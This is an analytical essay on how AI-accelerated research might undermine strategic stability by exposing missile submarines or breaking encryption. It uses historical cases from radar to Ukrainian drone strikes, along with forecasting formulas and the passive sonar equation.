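# Forecasting when AI will upset strategic balances that experts thought stable

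## What keeps a strategic balance stable and how AI could change it

A strategic balance is a lasting relation between rivals in which neither expects to gain by attacking or coercing the other, because some task stays too hard. Two such tasks are finding a nuclear-armed submarine hiding in the open ocean and reading an encrypted message without the key. Governments have long assumed that rivals could do neither, and have arranged their nuclear forces and communications accordingly. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could make either task easy, and in 2026 it began to weaken confidence that encrypted messages would stay unreadable. People who plan submarines or codes decades ahead would like some warning of such a change.

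*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes strategic stability, an idea closely related to strategic balance, as the absence of pressure to strike first. Without that pressure, two states that both want to avoid war can wait even in a crisis, and war starts only if one of them deliberately chooses it. The two states do not need equal forces. A small nuclear power can have a stable balance with a much larger one, as long as the larger power cannot disarm it before it retaliates.

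### The hidden submarine and the encrypted message

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) gave an early and influential account of why it is hard to get. Deterrence depended on survivability, the chance that a weapon or force escapes destruction in a surprise attack, so a count of weapons before the war could badly mislead. Many writers of the time supposed instead that a few hydrogen bombs on each side would keep the peace more or less automatically. One journalist claimed that attacking would be madness even if ten thousand Soviet missiles faced ten obsolete American bombers. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, calculated that each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving, even if the ten were kept at separate places in shelters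 that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater.

The main modern answer to that problem is the missile submarine (SSBN, in naval shorthand), a nuclear-powered boat whose only job is to carry long-range nuclear missiles and stay hidden. The United States has 14 and plans to replace them with 12 new Columbia-class boats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). The same document quotes the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review, which described submarines on patrol as "at present, virtually undetectable" but promised to hedge against advances in anti-submarine warfare.

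Encryption rests on hardness assumptions, which are beliefs that particular mathematical problems cannot be solved in practical time. One common method starts from two very large prime numbers. A computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but recovering the primes from the product would take longer than any eavesdropper could wait, at least by the best published methods for ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that a faster method does not exist. Cryptographers believe there is none because many able people have looked for one and failed.

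A submarine's concealment can weaken gradually, because it depends on the submarine's noise, the state of the water, the enemy's sensors and the number of ships the enemy can send, and each of these can shift slightly against the submarine from year to year. Encryption relies on a hardness assumption, which holds that no fast method exists for solving a particular mathematical problem. That assumption is already true or false, and if it is false, users are secure only until somebody finds the method.

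They also depend on each other. A submarine that nobody can find is of little use as a deterrent if its crew cannot trust the order to fire. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, lists broken encryption among the scientific advances that could upset deterrence, because it would bring risks of forged messages, misperception and escalation.

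### Three routes by which AI could matter

Most obviously, AI could itself do the hard task of finding submarines. Undersea sensors also pick up shipping, waves and animals, and a trained model can sort a submarine's faint mechanical sound from these. Horowitz gives the example of Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that sought to build large oceanographic datasets and train systems to outperform people at tracking. Pruet and colleagues point to long-standing work on combining several kinds of signal and on magnetic detection, which looks for the small disturbance a metal hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. But a better classifier cannot find a submarine whose signal never reached a sensor in usable form.

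AI could instead speed up the research that makes the task easy. Superconductors make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors, but current ones need deep cooling, which is hard to provide at sea. Pruet and colleagues report early signs that AI can help find materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, but no confirmed breakthrough. If AI helped find such a material, engineers could build the sensor and the navy could operate it with ordinary software rather than AI. Cryptography is a close parallel, because an AI system would only have to discover a decryption method, which any suitable computer could then run.

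The remaining way AI could upset a balance is by lowering costs. A state may know how to do something once but lack the people to do it a thousand times. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that AI will change cyber operations mainly by easing the shortage of human experts, which has done the most to limit their strategic results so far. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* likewise predicts that AI will reduce the time, expertise and effort that attacks require. Both concern computer networks, and the argument applies only partly to submarines. Uncrewed vessels that steer themselves would reduce crew costs, but cheaper expertise would not by itself make batteries cheap. Horowitz notes that monitoring even the submarines that must pass through known narrow waters would take so many sensors that batteries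 and miniature electronics would have to improve as well.

A forecaster who watches only one route can miss a change that comes by another. Someone who follows sonar trials would see better signal processing coming, but might learn nothing about a new superconductor or theorem. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI will allow significant discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside.

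### A century of research in ten years

That OpenAI paper, dated February 2026, deserves a closer look because it states the problem so starkly. Its authors interviewed senior figures in national security and some economists, and thank 18 people by name, among them former defence officials, weapons-laboratory directors and Horowitz. They sort AI's effects on relations between states into three pathways:

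- changes in deterrence and in the ability to project force, where the central uncertainty is whether AI will greatly accelerate militarily important science;
- changes in the resources that national power needs, where it is whether unequal computing capacity will become unequal power;
- changes in how well states can understand their rivals, where it is whether AI will shorten the life of secrets.

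Submarine detection belongs to the deterrence pathway, and codebreaking is relevant to both that pathway and the one about secrets. The authors distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said behind closed doors, from technological secrets, such as a technique in physics or mathematics. A sufficiently good reasoner can discover a technological secret without stealing anything. Their example is public-key cryptography, which Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered and kept secret for years before outside researchers described it in the open literature.

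None of the people consulted for the paper expressed confidence in predicting how this will turn out. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. These were conversations, not a structured survey, and the paper gives no probabilities. Its authors also work for a company with an interest in AI looking consequential. Still, it deserves some weight when people who have run the relevant institutions admit they don't know, because their professional incentives mostly favour sounding sure.

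The paper then describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. The decade from 2030 to 2040 would bring progress that would ordinarily take a hundred years, so sensors in 2040 would be as advanced as planners had expected them to be in 2130.

Submarines stay in service for a long time by comparison. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first Columbia boat was about 65 percent complete, with delivery expected in 2028, though 19FortyFive notes that the Navy's budget papers still list March 2029. The design life is 42 years, so the first boat should retire around 2070. The Navy plans to buy the twelfth in fiscal year 2035. Pruet and colleagues calculate that before this last boat first deploys, science will already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the boat's life. Their calculation implies a retirement date of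 about 2080, which is slightly early for a boat that enters service after 2040, but a few years hardly matter on the scale of a century.

The supposition is easier to judge if we vary the factor of ten. If research runs *k* times faster from 2030, the level once expected in year *L* arrives in year 2030 + (*L* − 2030)/*k*.

| Speed of research from 2030 | Ordinary years of progress by 2040 | Level expected in 2070 arrives | Level expected in 2080 arrives |
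|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 2070 | 2080 |
| 2 times | 20 | 2050 | 2055 |
| 3.6 times | 36 | 2041 | 2044 |
| 10 times | 100 | 2034 | 2035 |

The 3.6 in the table assumes that AI makes four-fifths of the work (analysis, design, simulation) ten times faster, while the remaining fifth (sea trials, building prototypes) keeps its old pace. The whole then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the time it used to, a speed-up of about 3.6. The split is invented, but in general the work that AI doesn't speed up soon takes most of the remaining time. Even a twofold speed-up would bring the sensing level of 2070 twenty years early, with most of the class still at sea.

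This illustration is not a forecast, since Pruet and colleagues put no probability on the tenfold figure and explicitly avoid predicting dates. Even a hundred years of ordinary research would not guarantee that submarines become detectable, because the sea may not carry a usable signal far enough and the side hiding the submarines does research too. The illustration shows only that the submarines' designers implicitly assume something about how fast science will advance over half a century.

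Pruet and colleagues compare optimistic and sceptical views of whether AI will greatly speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive has described a company goal of compressing the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, a tenfold acceleration. Kapoor and Narayanan, two critics of exaggerated claims about AI, warn that better predictions from wrong theories could slow science, because researchers would keep the flawed theories for longer. Sceptics also cite falling productivity per researcher as the literature grows, and basic weaknesses in the models. Optimists cite AI's ability to combine distant fields, its success in predicting experimental results, and some breakthroughs on problems that had resisted people. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but they find very few measurements and no sound way to project them forward.

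Much of this disagreement is about scientific understanding, but a strategic balance can fail without any. A navy could use a statistical model to locate submarines even if the model didn't embody a correct theory of the ocean. Likewise, a working codebreaking method is dangerous even if it teaches mathematicians nothing. The sceptics' point about slow experiments seems much more relevant to submarines than their point about flawed theories is, but it barely applies to cryptography.

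### Why a new capability is not yet a shift

Imagine that a laboratory announces a far better magnetic sensor in 2034. A forecaster who had predicted the sensor would have been right about a capability, and would still not know whether missile submarines had stopped deterring anyone. For that, five things have to hold by the date in question:

1. The capability exists (E): somebody can do the hard task at least in trials.
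2. It works as a system (W), with its sensors, computers, communications and weapons joined together under real conditions.
3. A state has fielded it at the necessary scale (F).
4. The other side has not countered it (N).
5. Leaders believe in it (B) strongly enough to act differently.

The probability of a shift along this path is then a product, in which each term assumes that the earlier conditions already hold:

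P(shift) = P(E) × P(W | E) × P(F | E, W) × P(N | E, W, F) × P(B | E, W, F, N)

If each step has a 70 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 17 percent. Wohlstetter reasoned similarly about the other side of the problem, the retaliatory force. He listed six hurdles it must clear: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy targets despite shelters and evacuation. Failure at any one would defeat the force, and the enemy could choose which hurdles to make harder.

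Products like this are easy to misuse because each later term is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If AI has invented a revolutionary sensor, it can probably also help turn that sensor into a working system. Someone who estimates each step as if nothing else had changed will therefore multiply several numbers that are too low. But the same AI would also help the side that is hiding, so the estimate for the fourth term may well be too high.

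The formula also leaves out fear. Horowitz argues that AI's effects on stability depend on what states believe about the technology as well as on what it can do, and that people often overrate a technology early in its life. A government that wrongly thinks its submarines have become visible may put its forces on hair-trigger alert, which is destabilising even though the capability doesn't exist. A full estimate therefore needs a second term for false alarms. A rival may also keep a real capability secret, and only its own leaders need to believe in the capability to be tempted to attack. Outsiders can therefore misjudge even the first link. Wohlstetter recalled that the physicist Patrick Blackett, writing in 1956, thought it unlikely that America had made hydrogen bombs small enough for intercontinental missiles. Within two years it was common knowledge that such missiles would carry them.

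Every step in destroying a submarine is difficult. Even after an attacker finds a boat, it keeps moving while the report is sent and the weapon travels. Horowitz doubts that uncrewed underwater vehicles will be able to track submarines continuously soon, because they have to be quiet and long-lasting, they have little room for power, and communication under water is physically difficult. An attacker would also have to destroy nearly the whole fleet at once. If eight boats are at sea and the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all eight is about 43 percent, and a single surviving Columbia boat would carry up to 16 missiles. Assuming independence favors the defender, though, because one breakthrough in sensing could expose every boat of the same design together, and the fleet's size would then protect it much less.

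Opponents can also develop countermeasures to AI detection. The Australian defence paper *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* sums up AI's near-term military use as "find and fool", meaning that AI is excellent at picking objects out of clutter and that opponents can deceive it. An article in War on the Rocks goes further and describes hypothetical automated planners that would flood expensive sensors with convincing false signals. In a RAND report summarised by the MIT Security Studies Program (2026), Burdette and colleagues treat hiding versus finding as one of four basic contests that AI could reshape, and advise the US military to look for ways to use AI in deception. Forecasters can infer fairly little from a detector's success against an unprepared submarine about how it would perform against one whose navy has had ten years to respond.

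In cryptography, one mathematical finding can take an attacker through most of the chain. The method is information, so copying it takes almost no effort, and fielding it may only require running a program on machines the attacker already owns. The attacker, at least, can also easily become convinced that the method works by testing it on a real message and seeing whether readable text comes out. The second link can still fail, because a method that is faster in theory may be far too slow against the key sizes in use, or may need a quantum computer that nobody has built.

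Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives each capability a 30 percent chance of existing by some date. If each of the four later links is 50 percent likely for submarines, the chance of a shift is about 2 percent. If each is 90 percent likely for cryptography, the chance is about 20 percent. The chances of a shift differ by a factor of ten even though the forecasts of the technology are identical.

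Adoption accounts for much of that gap. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well institutions assimilate it. He compared them to a guest at a lavish meal whose "jaw is wired shut". In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he explained why they tend to be slow to adapt. New companies replace those that fail to adapt, but nobody starts a new navy to replace the US Navy. Each armed service weights its budgets and promotions towards what it already does, and tends to ask how a new tool can improve an old task. Horowitz similarly judges that leading in the technology itself is "less than half the battle" for military power.

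Slow institutions help protect submarines, but they put encrypted messages at risk. A country hunting submarines has to buy, crew and connect a vast new system, so delay favours the side that hides. With encryption, the defender has to adopt the new technology, replacing codes across governments, companies and weapons. Pruet and colleagues recall that the quantum method for breaking common codes dates from 1994, and that the US standards agency announced a competition for replacements only in 2015. Those replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, are encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers, and organisations need years more to install them. Meanwhile an adversary can record encrypted traffic and wait until it can break the codes, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". New codes do not protect the messages it has already recorded. Danzig described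 the advantage of moving first in cyber operations as significant but perishable, and an attacker with a new codebreaking method loses that advantage only as fast as defenders replace their codes.

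## What past military and technical surprises show

Some balances that experts thought stable have shifted, sometimes within a few years of a new technology's first working demonstration. Others have survived decades of confident predictions that they would soon end. Both kinds of case help show how much warning forecasters can expect, but there are few of them, and governments hid much of the evidence at the time.

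### Bombers, U-boats and the first Soviet bomb

In November 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Most British airmen agreed, with good reason given the equipment of the day. Bombers flew almost as fast as fighters, and defenders learned of a raid only when somebody saw or heard it, which left fighters too little time to climb and intercept.

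The first sign of a change came on 26 February 1935, when the physicist Robert Watson-Watt and his colleague Arnold Wilkins, working near Daventry in central England, detected a bomber about eight miles away by the radio waves it reflected. In the summer of 1940, the Royal Air Force denied Germany control of the air over southern England by day. It relied on radar, but also on ground observers, telephone lines, plotting rooms, faster fighters and a well-drilled routine for directing pilots to raids by radio. A few scientists and air officers had expected this since 1935, but they worked in secret, so a well-informed newspaper reader in 1938 had little reason to abandon Baldwin's view. Baldwin was not wholly wrong, since German bombers attacked London by night throughout the winter of 1940–41 with light losses.

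The Royal Navy entered the Second World War overconfident in its defenses against submarines. Between the wars it had developed active sonar, which finds a submerged submarine by bouncing sound off it, and it expected this to protect convoys. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, explains why sonar failed. The German commander Karl Dönitz trained U-boat crews to attack at night on the surface, where sonar was useless, and later in groups that used radio to gather. Between June and October 1940 Britain lost 1.4 million tons of merchant shipping, and about 30 percent of those losses came from convoys.

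The Allies reversed this in the spring and summer of 1943, about a year after they began to use patrol aircraft with microwave radar, which could detect a surfaced submarine at 20 to 30 miles. A U-boat that dived lost most of its speed and its radio contact, so it couldn't chase the convoy or join the other boats. Cote gives the aircraft the most credit, followed closely by the intelligence the Allies got from locating and decrypting U-boat radio messages, and the civilian scientists who designed weapons and worked out how best to use them. The effort was also enormous. Britain alone had about 875 escorts with sonar, 41 escort carriers and 300 patrol aircraft, against a peak of 240 operational U-boats.

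Some of the delay occurred because the air forces wanted the same long-range aircraft for bombing Germany, not because the technology had yet to be invented. German commanders never accepted that the Allies had broken their codes, so they misunderstood why they were losing. The Allied victory was also fragile, because by the end of the war Germany was deploying the Type XXI, a submarine with much larger batteries and a breathing tube (a snorkel) for its diesel engine. It made most of the Allies' methods ineffective, but it arrived too late to affect the outcome.

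American forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb differed mainly about when it would arrive. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, well ahead of many American estimates. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September, three weeks after the test, still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years, partly because he wrongly believed it lacked good uranium ore. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, came much closer. In September 1944 they warned that a country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. After Hiroshima, everyone knew that a bomb could work, but Soviet ore, industry and espionage remained uncertain.

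### The Soviet submarines that outsiders thought were hidden

In the 1950s most analysts at RAND, including Wohlstetter, assumed that the United States knew little about where Soviet bombers were based. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) shows how wrong they were. American intelligence had debriefed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and Strategic Air Command used the results to choose targets. Andrew Marshall, one of the few at RAND who knew this, complained in 1960 that his colleagues had looked like "babes in the woods" in front of Air Force audiences.

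Experts then made much the same mistake about missile submarines, which were easier to track than they believed. Henry Kissinger expected the submarine's elusiveness to bring about a strategic stalemate, and the physicist Richard Garwin called it "inconceivable" that anyone could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. But from the late 1960s the US Navy routinely followed Soviet missile submarines, in some cases for an entire patrol.

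The method began with physics that had been in the open literature since 1948. Sound slows as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the slow layer in between and stay trapped there, so low-frequency sound can travel hundreds or thousands of miles. In 1951 the Navy tested a line of underwater microphones in this layer off the Bahamas, and by 1958 its Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS) covered the American east coast.

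Signal processing then extended the range. A submarine's pumps, gears and propeller produce steady tones, while ocean noise is spread over all frequencies, so a receiver tuned to the narrow bands containing those tones excludes most of the noise. Early trials had detected surface ships at roughly 100 miles. With narrow-band processing, SOSUS could detect a submarine across an entire ocean basin in good conditions. In July 1962, an array off Barbados picked up a Soviet nuclear submarine as it passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

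SOSUS could locate a Soviet submarine only roughly. Patrol aircraft or a quiet American attack submarine then had to find it, and the attack submarine could follow it from behind, where the Soviet boat's own sonar could not hear. Trailing was risky, and in 1970 alone American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet boats they were following.

An attentive outsider could have guessed some of this. Cote reprints an exchange from a 1964 congressional hearing in which Rear Admiral E.B. Hooper said the Navy already had a good capability against submarines. Congressman Robert Sikes objected that, if so, America's own Polaris missile submarines would be in jeopardy. Hooper replied that the situation was not symmetrical and that geography greatly favoured the Americans. His reply strongly suggested that only one side's submarines were safe, and it was on the public record long before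 most strategists took that idea seriously.

It is less clear how far this upset the nuclear balance. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, felt sure that the Navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. But Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any given date, and much of the evidence on intercepted signals is still secret. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but expects critics to object to how often they write "likely", "surely" and "could have". Mendenhall (2018), in *Fluid Foundations*, finds that even the most optimistic accounts do not claim enough certainty to tempt the United States into striking first. The Soviet Union also had a large force of land-based missiles. The safest reading is that the Navy had fielded a working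 capability that most outside experts thought impossible, but that nobody has shown it would have disarmed the Soviet Union.

The advantage then faded, first because Soviet missiles gained range and later because Soviet submarines became quieter. From 1973 the Soviet Navy deployed the Delta class, whose missiles flew about 4,000 miles. Deltas could hit the United States from waters near home, protected by the rest of the fleet, and no longer had to pass the American microphones. American engineers had been predicting quieter Soviet submarines since the early 1960s and had been wrong each time. One recalled that he and his colleagues had "staked our reputations" on the Deltas being quiet in 1976, but the Deltas turned out to be loud. The Victor III attack submarine, first deployed in 1978, was quiet, but the US Navy fully grasped this only in 1981. By the mid-1980s the Akula class could pass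 SOSUS undetected.

Experts disagree about why the Soviets changed course. The Walker spy ring had been selling them American naval secrets for well over a decade. According to *The War Beneath the Seas* (Beck, Willenson and Horrock, 1985), former intelligence chief Bobby Ray Inman suggested that this information may have prompted both the quieter boats and the withdrawal to home waters. Other American experts thought American detection was so good that the Soviets had little choice anyway.

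### Small drones and Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks near several Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, many of them long-range bombers. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of those. The loss was serious by either estimate, because Russia no longer builds some of the types involved.

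Before Ukraine's drone attack, Russian commanders had left their bombers in the open and relied largely on distance to protect them. They had been warned in August 2023, when a small drone burned a bomber at the Soltsy air base in north-western Russia. Soon afterwards, crews elsewhere were laying car tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Military writers had been discussing the threat of cheap drones to parked aircraft for about a decade. Ukraine spent eighteen months planning the attack and used existing technology, combining hobby-style drones, mobile-phone networks and ordinary trucks. Ukrainian officials said that software took over some flights when operators lost the signal, so AI played a part, but probably a modest one.

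Pruet and colleagues cite the war in Ukraine as a case where uncrewed systems and digital operations together undermined assumptions about how well large weapons survive. That seems right for bombers on a runway, which Ukraine's strikes made much less survivable. But Russia still had its missiles in silos and submarines, so it kept its second-strike capability.

### Alarms about a transparent ocean

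From the late 1970s, some American scientists and officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to detect submarines from space. A submerged submarine disturbs the water around it, which may produce very faint waves at the surface. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes collected along a satellite's path into one sharp image, might detect these waves.

The fear had some scientific basis. In 1978 the American satellite Seasat produced radar images of ship wakes that were much narrower than the standard theory allowed, and nobody had a satisfactory explanation. *Soviet oceanographic synthetic aperture radar (SAR) research*, an American study of the Soviet programme, cites those wakes as a reason to doubt that existing models could predict how visible a submarine would be.

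*The U.S. Submarine Fleet* (1985), a policy paper, mentions more than a dozen proposed methods of detecting submarines, including lasers to follow changes in plankton behind a submarine, sensors for the heat it leaves in the water, and searches for flakes of its paint. The physicist Robert Jastrow considered success with radar "a question of when, not if". Lowell Wood, a laser researcher at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, expected submarines to become visible possibly by 1990 and probably by 1995. The paper also describes Soviet trials in which radar on a space station and on aircraft reportedly tracked the Soviets' own submarines at a depth of about 300 feet. The National Security Agency reported that the radar had succeeded, but the U.S. Navy, citing a Defense Intelligence Agency report, maintained that such radar could not detect submarines.

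The policy paper dismisses the problem of false alarms too quickly. It says that ten false alarms for every real submarine would raise the number of warheads needed from 60 to 300. That would make eleven targets per submarine, so the number should be 660. Even 660 was only about 5 percent of the Soviet arsenal the paper assumes, so the error barely weakens its argument. The larger problem was that nobody had publicly shown that radar could find a submarine whose general location wasn't already known. Beck and colleagues describe a trial in which the US Navy gave NASA the general locations of two submarines moving slowly just below the surface, and NASA still couldn't find them. They add that some outside experts suspected the Navy of passing off successes as failures to mislead the Soviets.

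Babcock (1986), in *Soviets Reportedly Step Up Research to Detect U.S. Subs*, reported that a 60-person CIA working group could not rule out the detection of submarines by radar from space, because the science was too uncertain. The Navy saw no realistic possibility of a threatening system in the 1990s. Admiral Kinnaird McKee, who ran its nuclear propulsion programme, told Congress, "The ocean turns transparent every year at budget time." Navy officials thought that other services were after the Navy's share of the nuclear budget, while some participants in the CIA study complained that Navy staff and contractors were helping to run the study.

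On the public evidence, the Navy's forecast was right and Wood's was wrong. According to Mendenhall, a Russian official was still predicting in 1992 that radar and optical sensors in space would expose submarines within five to ten years. This implies Moscow still had no working system two years after Wood's earlier date, and the official's own deadline passed in 2002 with no public sign of one. The CIA group's more cautious answer also still looks right, since the group gave no date and claimed only that the question was open.

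Wake detection, one of the feared methods, did work at short range. International Business Times reported from declassified files that a Soviet submarine with wake sensors once trailed an American one unnoticed for six days. A submarine that is already close behind another can follow a wake that nobody could find by searching an ocean.

The US Navy also raised false alarms. In 1946 its intelligence staff expected the Soviets to have 300 submarines equivalent to the German Type XXI by 1950. Between 1949 and 1958 the Soviets commissioned only 21 boats that matched it and 236 smaller, less capable ones. The Alfa submarine, which appeared in 1970, could reach 45 knots, which threatened to make American torpedoes obsolete. The Soviets built only six in the main series. Still, as Cote points out, the alarm led to much better torpedoes, which were useful against the slower boats that the Soviets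 built in large numbers.

| Case | What people commonly believed | What happened | Time from first sign | Who saw it coming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight bombing of Britain | Nobody can stop bombers | Radar and a control system made interception possible | 5 years (1935–1940) | A few scientists and RAF officers, in secret |
| U-boats in the Atlantic | German commanders trusted surface attacks in groups | Radar aircraft, codebreaking and many escorts defeated them | About 1 year (1942–1943) | Allied naval and scientific staff |
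| First Soviet atomic bomb | Official estimates favoured the early 1950s | The Soviets tested one in 1949 | 4 years (from 1945) | Bush and Conant |
| Tracking of Soviet missile submarines | Submarines at sea are safe | The US Navy trailed many of them | About 17 years (1951 to the late 1960s) | The US Navy, but few outsiders |
| Loss of that advantage | Soviet boats would stay within reach | Longer-range missiles, then quieter boats | 10 to 25 years after the first predictions | Navy engineers, repeatedly too early |
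| Russian bombers on the ground | Distance protects them | Small drones launched from trucks hit them | Under 2 years (2023–2025) | Some military writers |
| Submarines seen from space | Dated warnings pointed to the 1990s | No public sign of it | 48 years since Seasat, no shift | Navy sceptics, so far |
| Very fast Soviet submarines | American torpedoes would soon be obsolete | The Soviets built only a handful | No shift | Few; the Navy prepared for a larger fleet |

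The dates in the fourth column are partly a matter of choice. For example, counting from the physics published in 1948 would add three years to the tracking case, and counting from the first small military drones would give a much longer warning in the Russian bomber case.

### Invention and adoption

Andrew Krepinevich's essay "Cavalry to Computer" (1994) is a standard account of how military revolutions happen. Krepinevich counts as many as ten since the fourteenth century and finds four ingredients in them: new technology, military systems that use it, new ways of fighting, and organisational change. Radar was only a new technology in 1935, but by 1940 the RAF had the other three ingredients as well.

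In an earlier book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz explained that who adopts an invention depends on how much it costs and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change, so few navies mastered them, and Britain, which had pioneered them, lost its early lead. SOSUS was similar, since it needed seabed cables, shore stations, aircraft and a new type of attack submarine. Ukraine's truck-launched drones cost little, and a small team could run the whole operation.

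An organisation can also ruin an invention that works. In the 1960s the US Navy put a small uncrewed helicopter called DASH on its destroyers to carry torpedoes to distant submarines. Cote thinks staffing caused most of the trouble, though people usually remember DASH as a technical failure. In Cote's account, the operators came from naval aviation, where nobody wanted a destroyer job that involved no flying. The submarine force did better by giving one unit both experimental equipment and real missions. When a new device proved useful at sea, the unit tended to keep it rather than return it to the manufacturer.

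In the cases where a balance did shift, several developments usually had to combine, and people could often see most of them separately in advance but didn't know about the last one. That was enough long-range aircraft in the right places in the case of the U-boats, and a way to get short-range drones close to the runway in the case of the Russian bombers. A forecaster who tracks only the most impressive invention will tend to raise the alarm too early, as with satellite radar, or overlook a less striking change, such as the longer range of Soviet missiles.

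The tracking of Soviet submarines also weakens the common argument that submarines must still be safe because nobody has reported otherwise. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 percent chance that some navy can already track a rival's missile submarines, and a 70 percent chance that outsiders wouldn't notice if it could. The lack of public reports then lowers the estimate only to about 7 percent (0.07 divided by 0.97). The 70 percent figure is invented, but the American case suggests that it should be high.

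### What a base rate can bear

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Six of the eight cases in the table ended in a real shift, but this base rate of 75 percent is useless for forecasting because people remember the cases that ended dramatically. Nobody keeps a list of the balances that someone doubted but that then held, and that list would be far longer.

It's better to count years than stories. The United States has had missile submarines at sea since 1960, with no publicly known loss of their concealment in 66 years. If an event has not happened in *n* years, and a forecaster starts out treating every possible yearly rate as equally likely, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is

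P = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

For the next ten years this gives 10/77, or about 13 percent. The result depends heavily on that starting assumption. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low rates and leads to about 7 percent. Because there are no events to count, we can't use the data to determine which is better.

It is also unclear how much those 66 years show about the ocean's ability to hide submarines. In 1961 SOSUS tracked the *George Washington*, America's first missile submarine, across the Atlantic to Britain. Anyone with the right equipment could have heard the boat, but only its own side had that equipment. Some of the unbroken record therefore reflects the opponent's weakness at detecting submarines. The Soviet fleet adds little evidence, because its early boats were exposed almost from the start. Forecasters could disagree about whether that exposure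 ended a stable balance or showed that none had existed.

A long run of failed predictions can also mislead. By 1976, American engineers had been wrongly expecting quiet Soviet submarines for about fifteen years. The same formula would have put the chance of one appearing in the next two years at 2/18, or 11 percent, and the Victor III arrived in 1978. That does little to refute the formula, since events with an 11 percent chance sometimes happen. But someone who had learned to dismiss the prediction would have stopped looking just before it came true, which is a reason to be cautious about McKee's joke too.

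AI raises a different problem, because the formula assumes that the past rate continues. Krepinevich's list suggests that it may not. The list has ten revolutions since the fourteenth century, or about one every sixty years, but four of them came after about 1850, or about one every thirty-five years. If discoveries depend on the amount of research done rather than the time elapsed, and AI doubles the pace of research, a decade would contain twenty years of research at the old pace, and the 13 percent estimate would rise to 23 percent. It would be 35 percent at 3.6 times the old pace and 60 percent at ten times.

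Those larger numbers come from applying the speed-up only to the side that is searching. During the Cold War, better listening also produced better hiding, because the US Navy used SOSUS to find unwanted noises in its own submarines and its designers then removed them. If AI helps both sides in the same way, much of the increase could disappear. The historical cases can't show which side AI will help more, so a forecaster who goes from 13 to 60 percent is relying almost entirely on the assumption that it will help the searching side more.

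## What technical studies say about finding missile submarines

Physics explains a good part of why submarines are hard to find and whether AI could change that, because the distance at which anyone can hear a submarine depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure or estimate. The long record of submarines staying hidden doesn't answer either question. Most of the recent technical studies predict that AI will help submarine hunters somewhat, but that missile submarines will remain very hard to find for at least twenty years.

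### Hearing a submarine

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller, and it emits no sound that could reveal the listener. Stefanick (2025) judges in *Undersea nuclear forces* that passive sonar on very quiet attack submarines or drones may be the most important near-term threat to missile submarines that patrol close to home, as Russian and Chinese ones do.

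Engineers measure sound in decibels, a scale on which 10 more decibels means ten times the power and 3 more means about twice. The passive sonar equation is

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

- Source level is the loudness of the submarine, as if measured one metre away.
- Transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on its way to the listener.
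- Noise level is the background sound of waves, ships and animals.
- Array gain is the advantage of combining many hydrophones, which favours sound from one direction over noise from all the others.
- Detection threshold is how far the signal must stand above the remaining noise before anyone can report a submarine without too many false alarms.

By convention, a signal excess of zero means an even chance of detection. If the source level is 120 decibels, the noise level 70, the array gain 20 and the threshold 10, signal excess is zero when the transmission loss is 120 − 70 + 20 − 10 = 60 decibels. If the sound spreads in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss at a range of *r* metres is 20 log₁₀ *r*, so the listener has an even chance of detecting the source at 1,000 metres.

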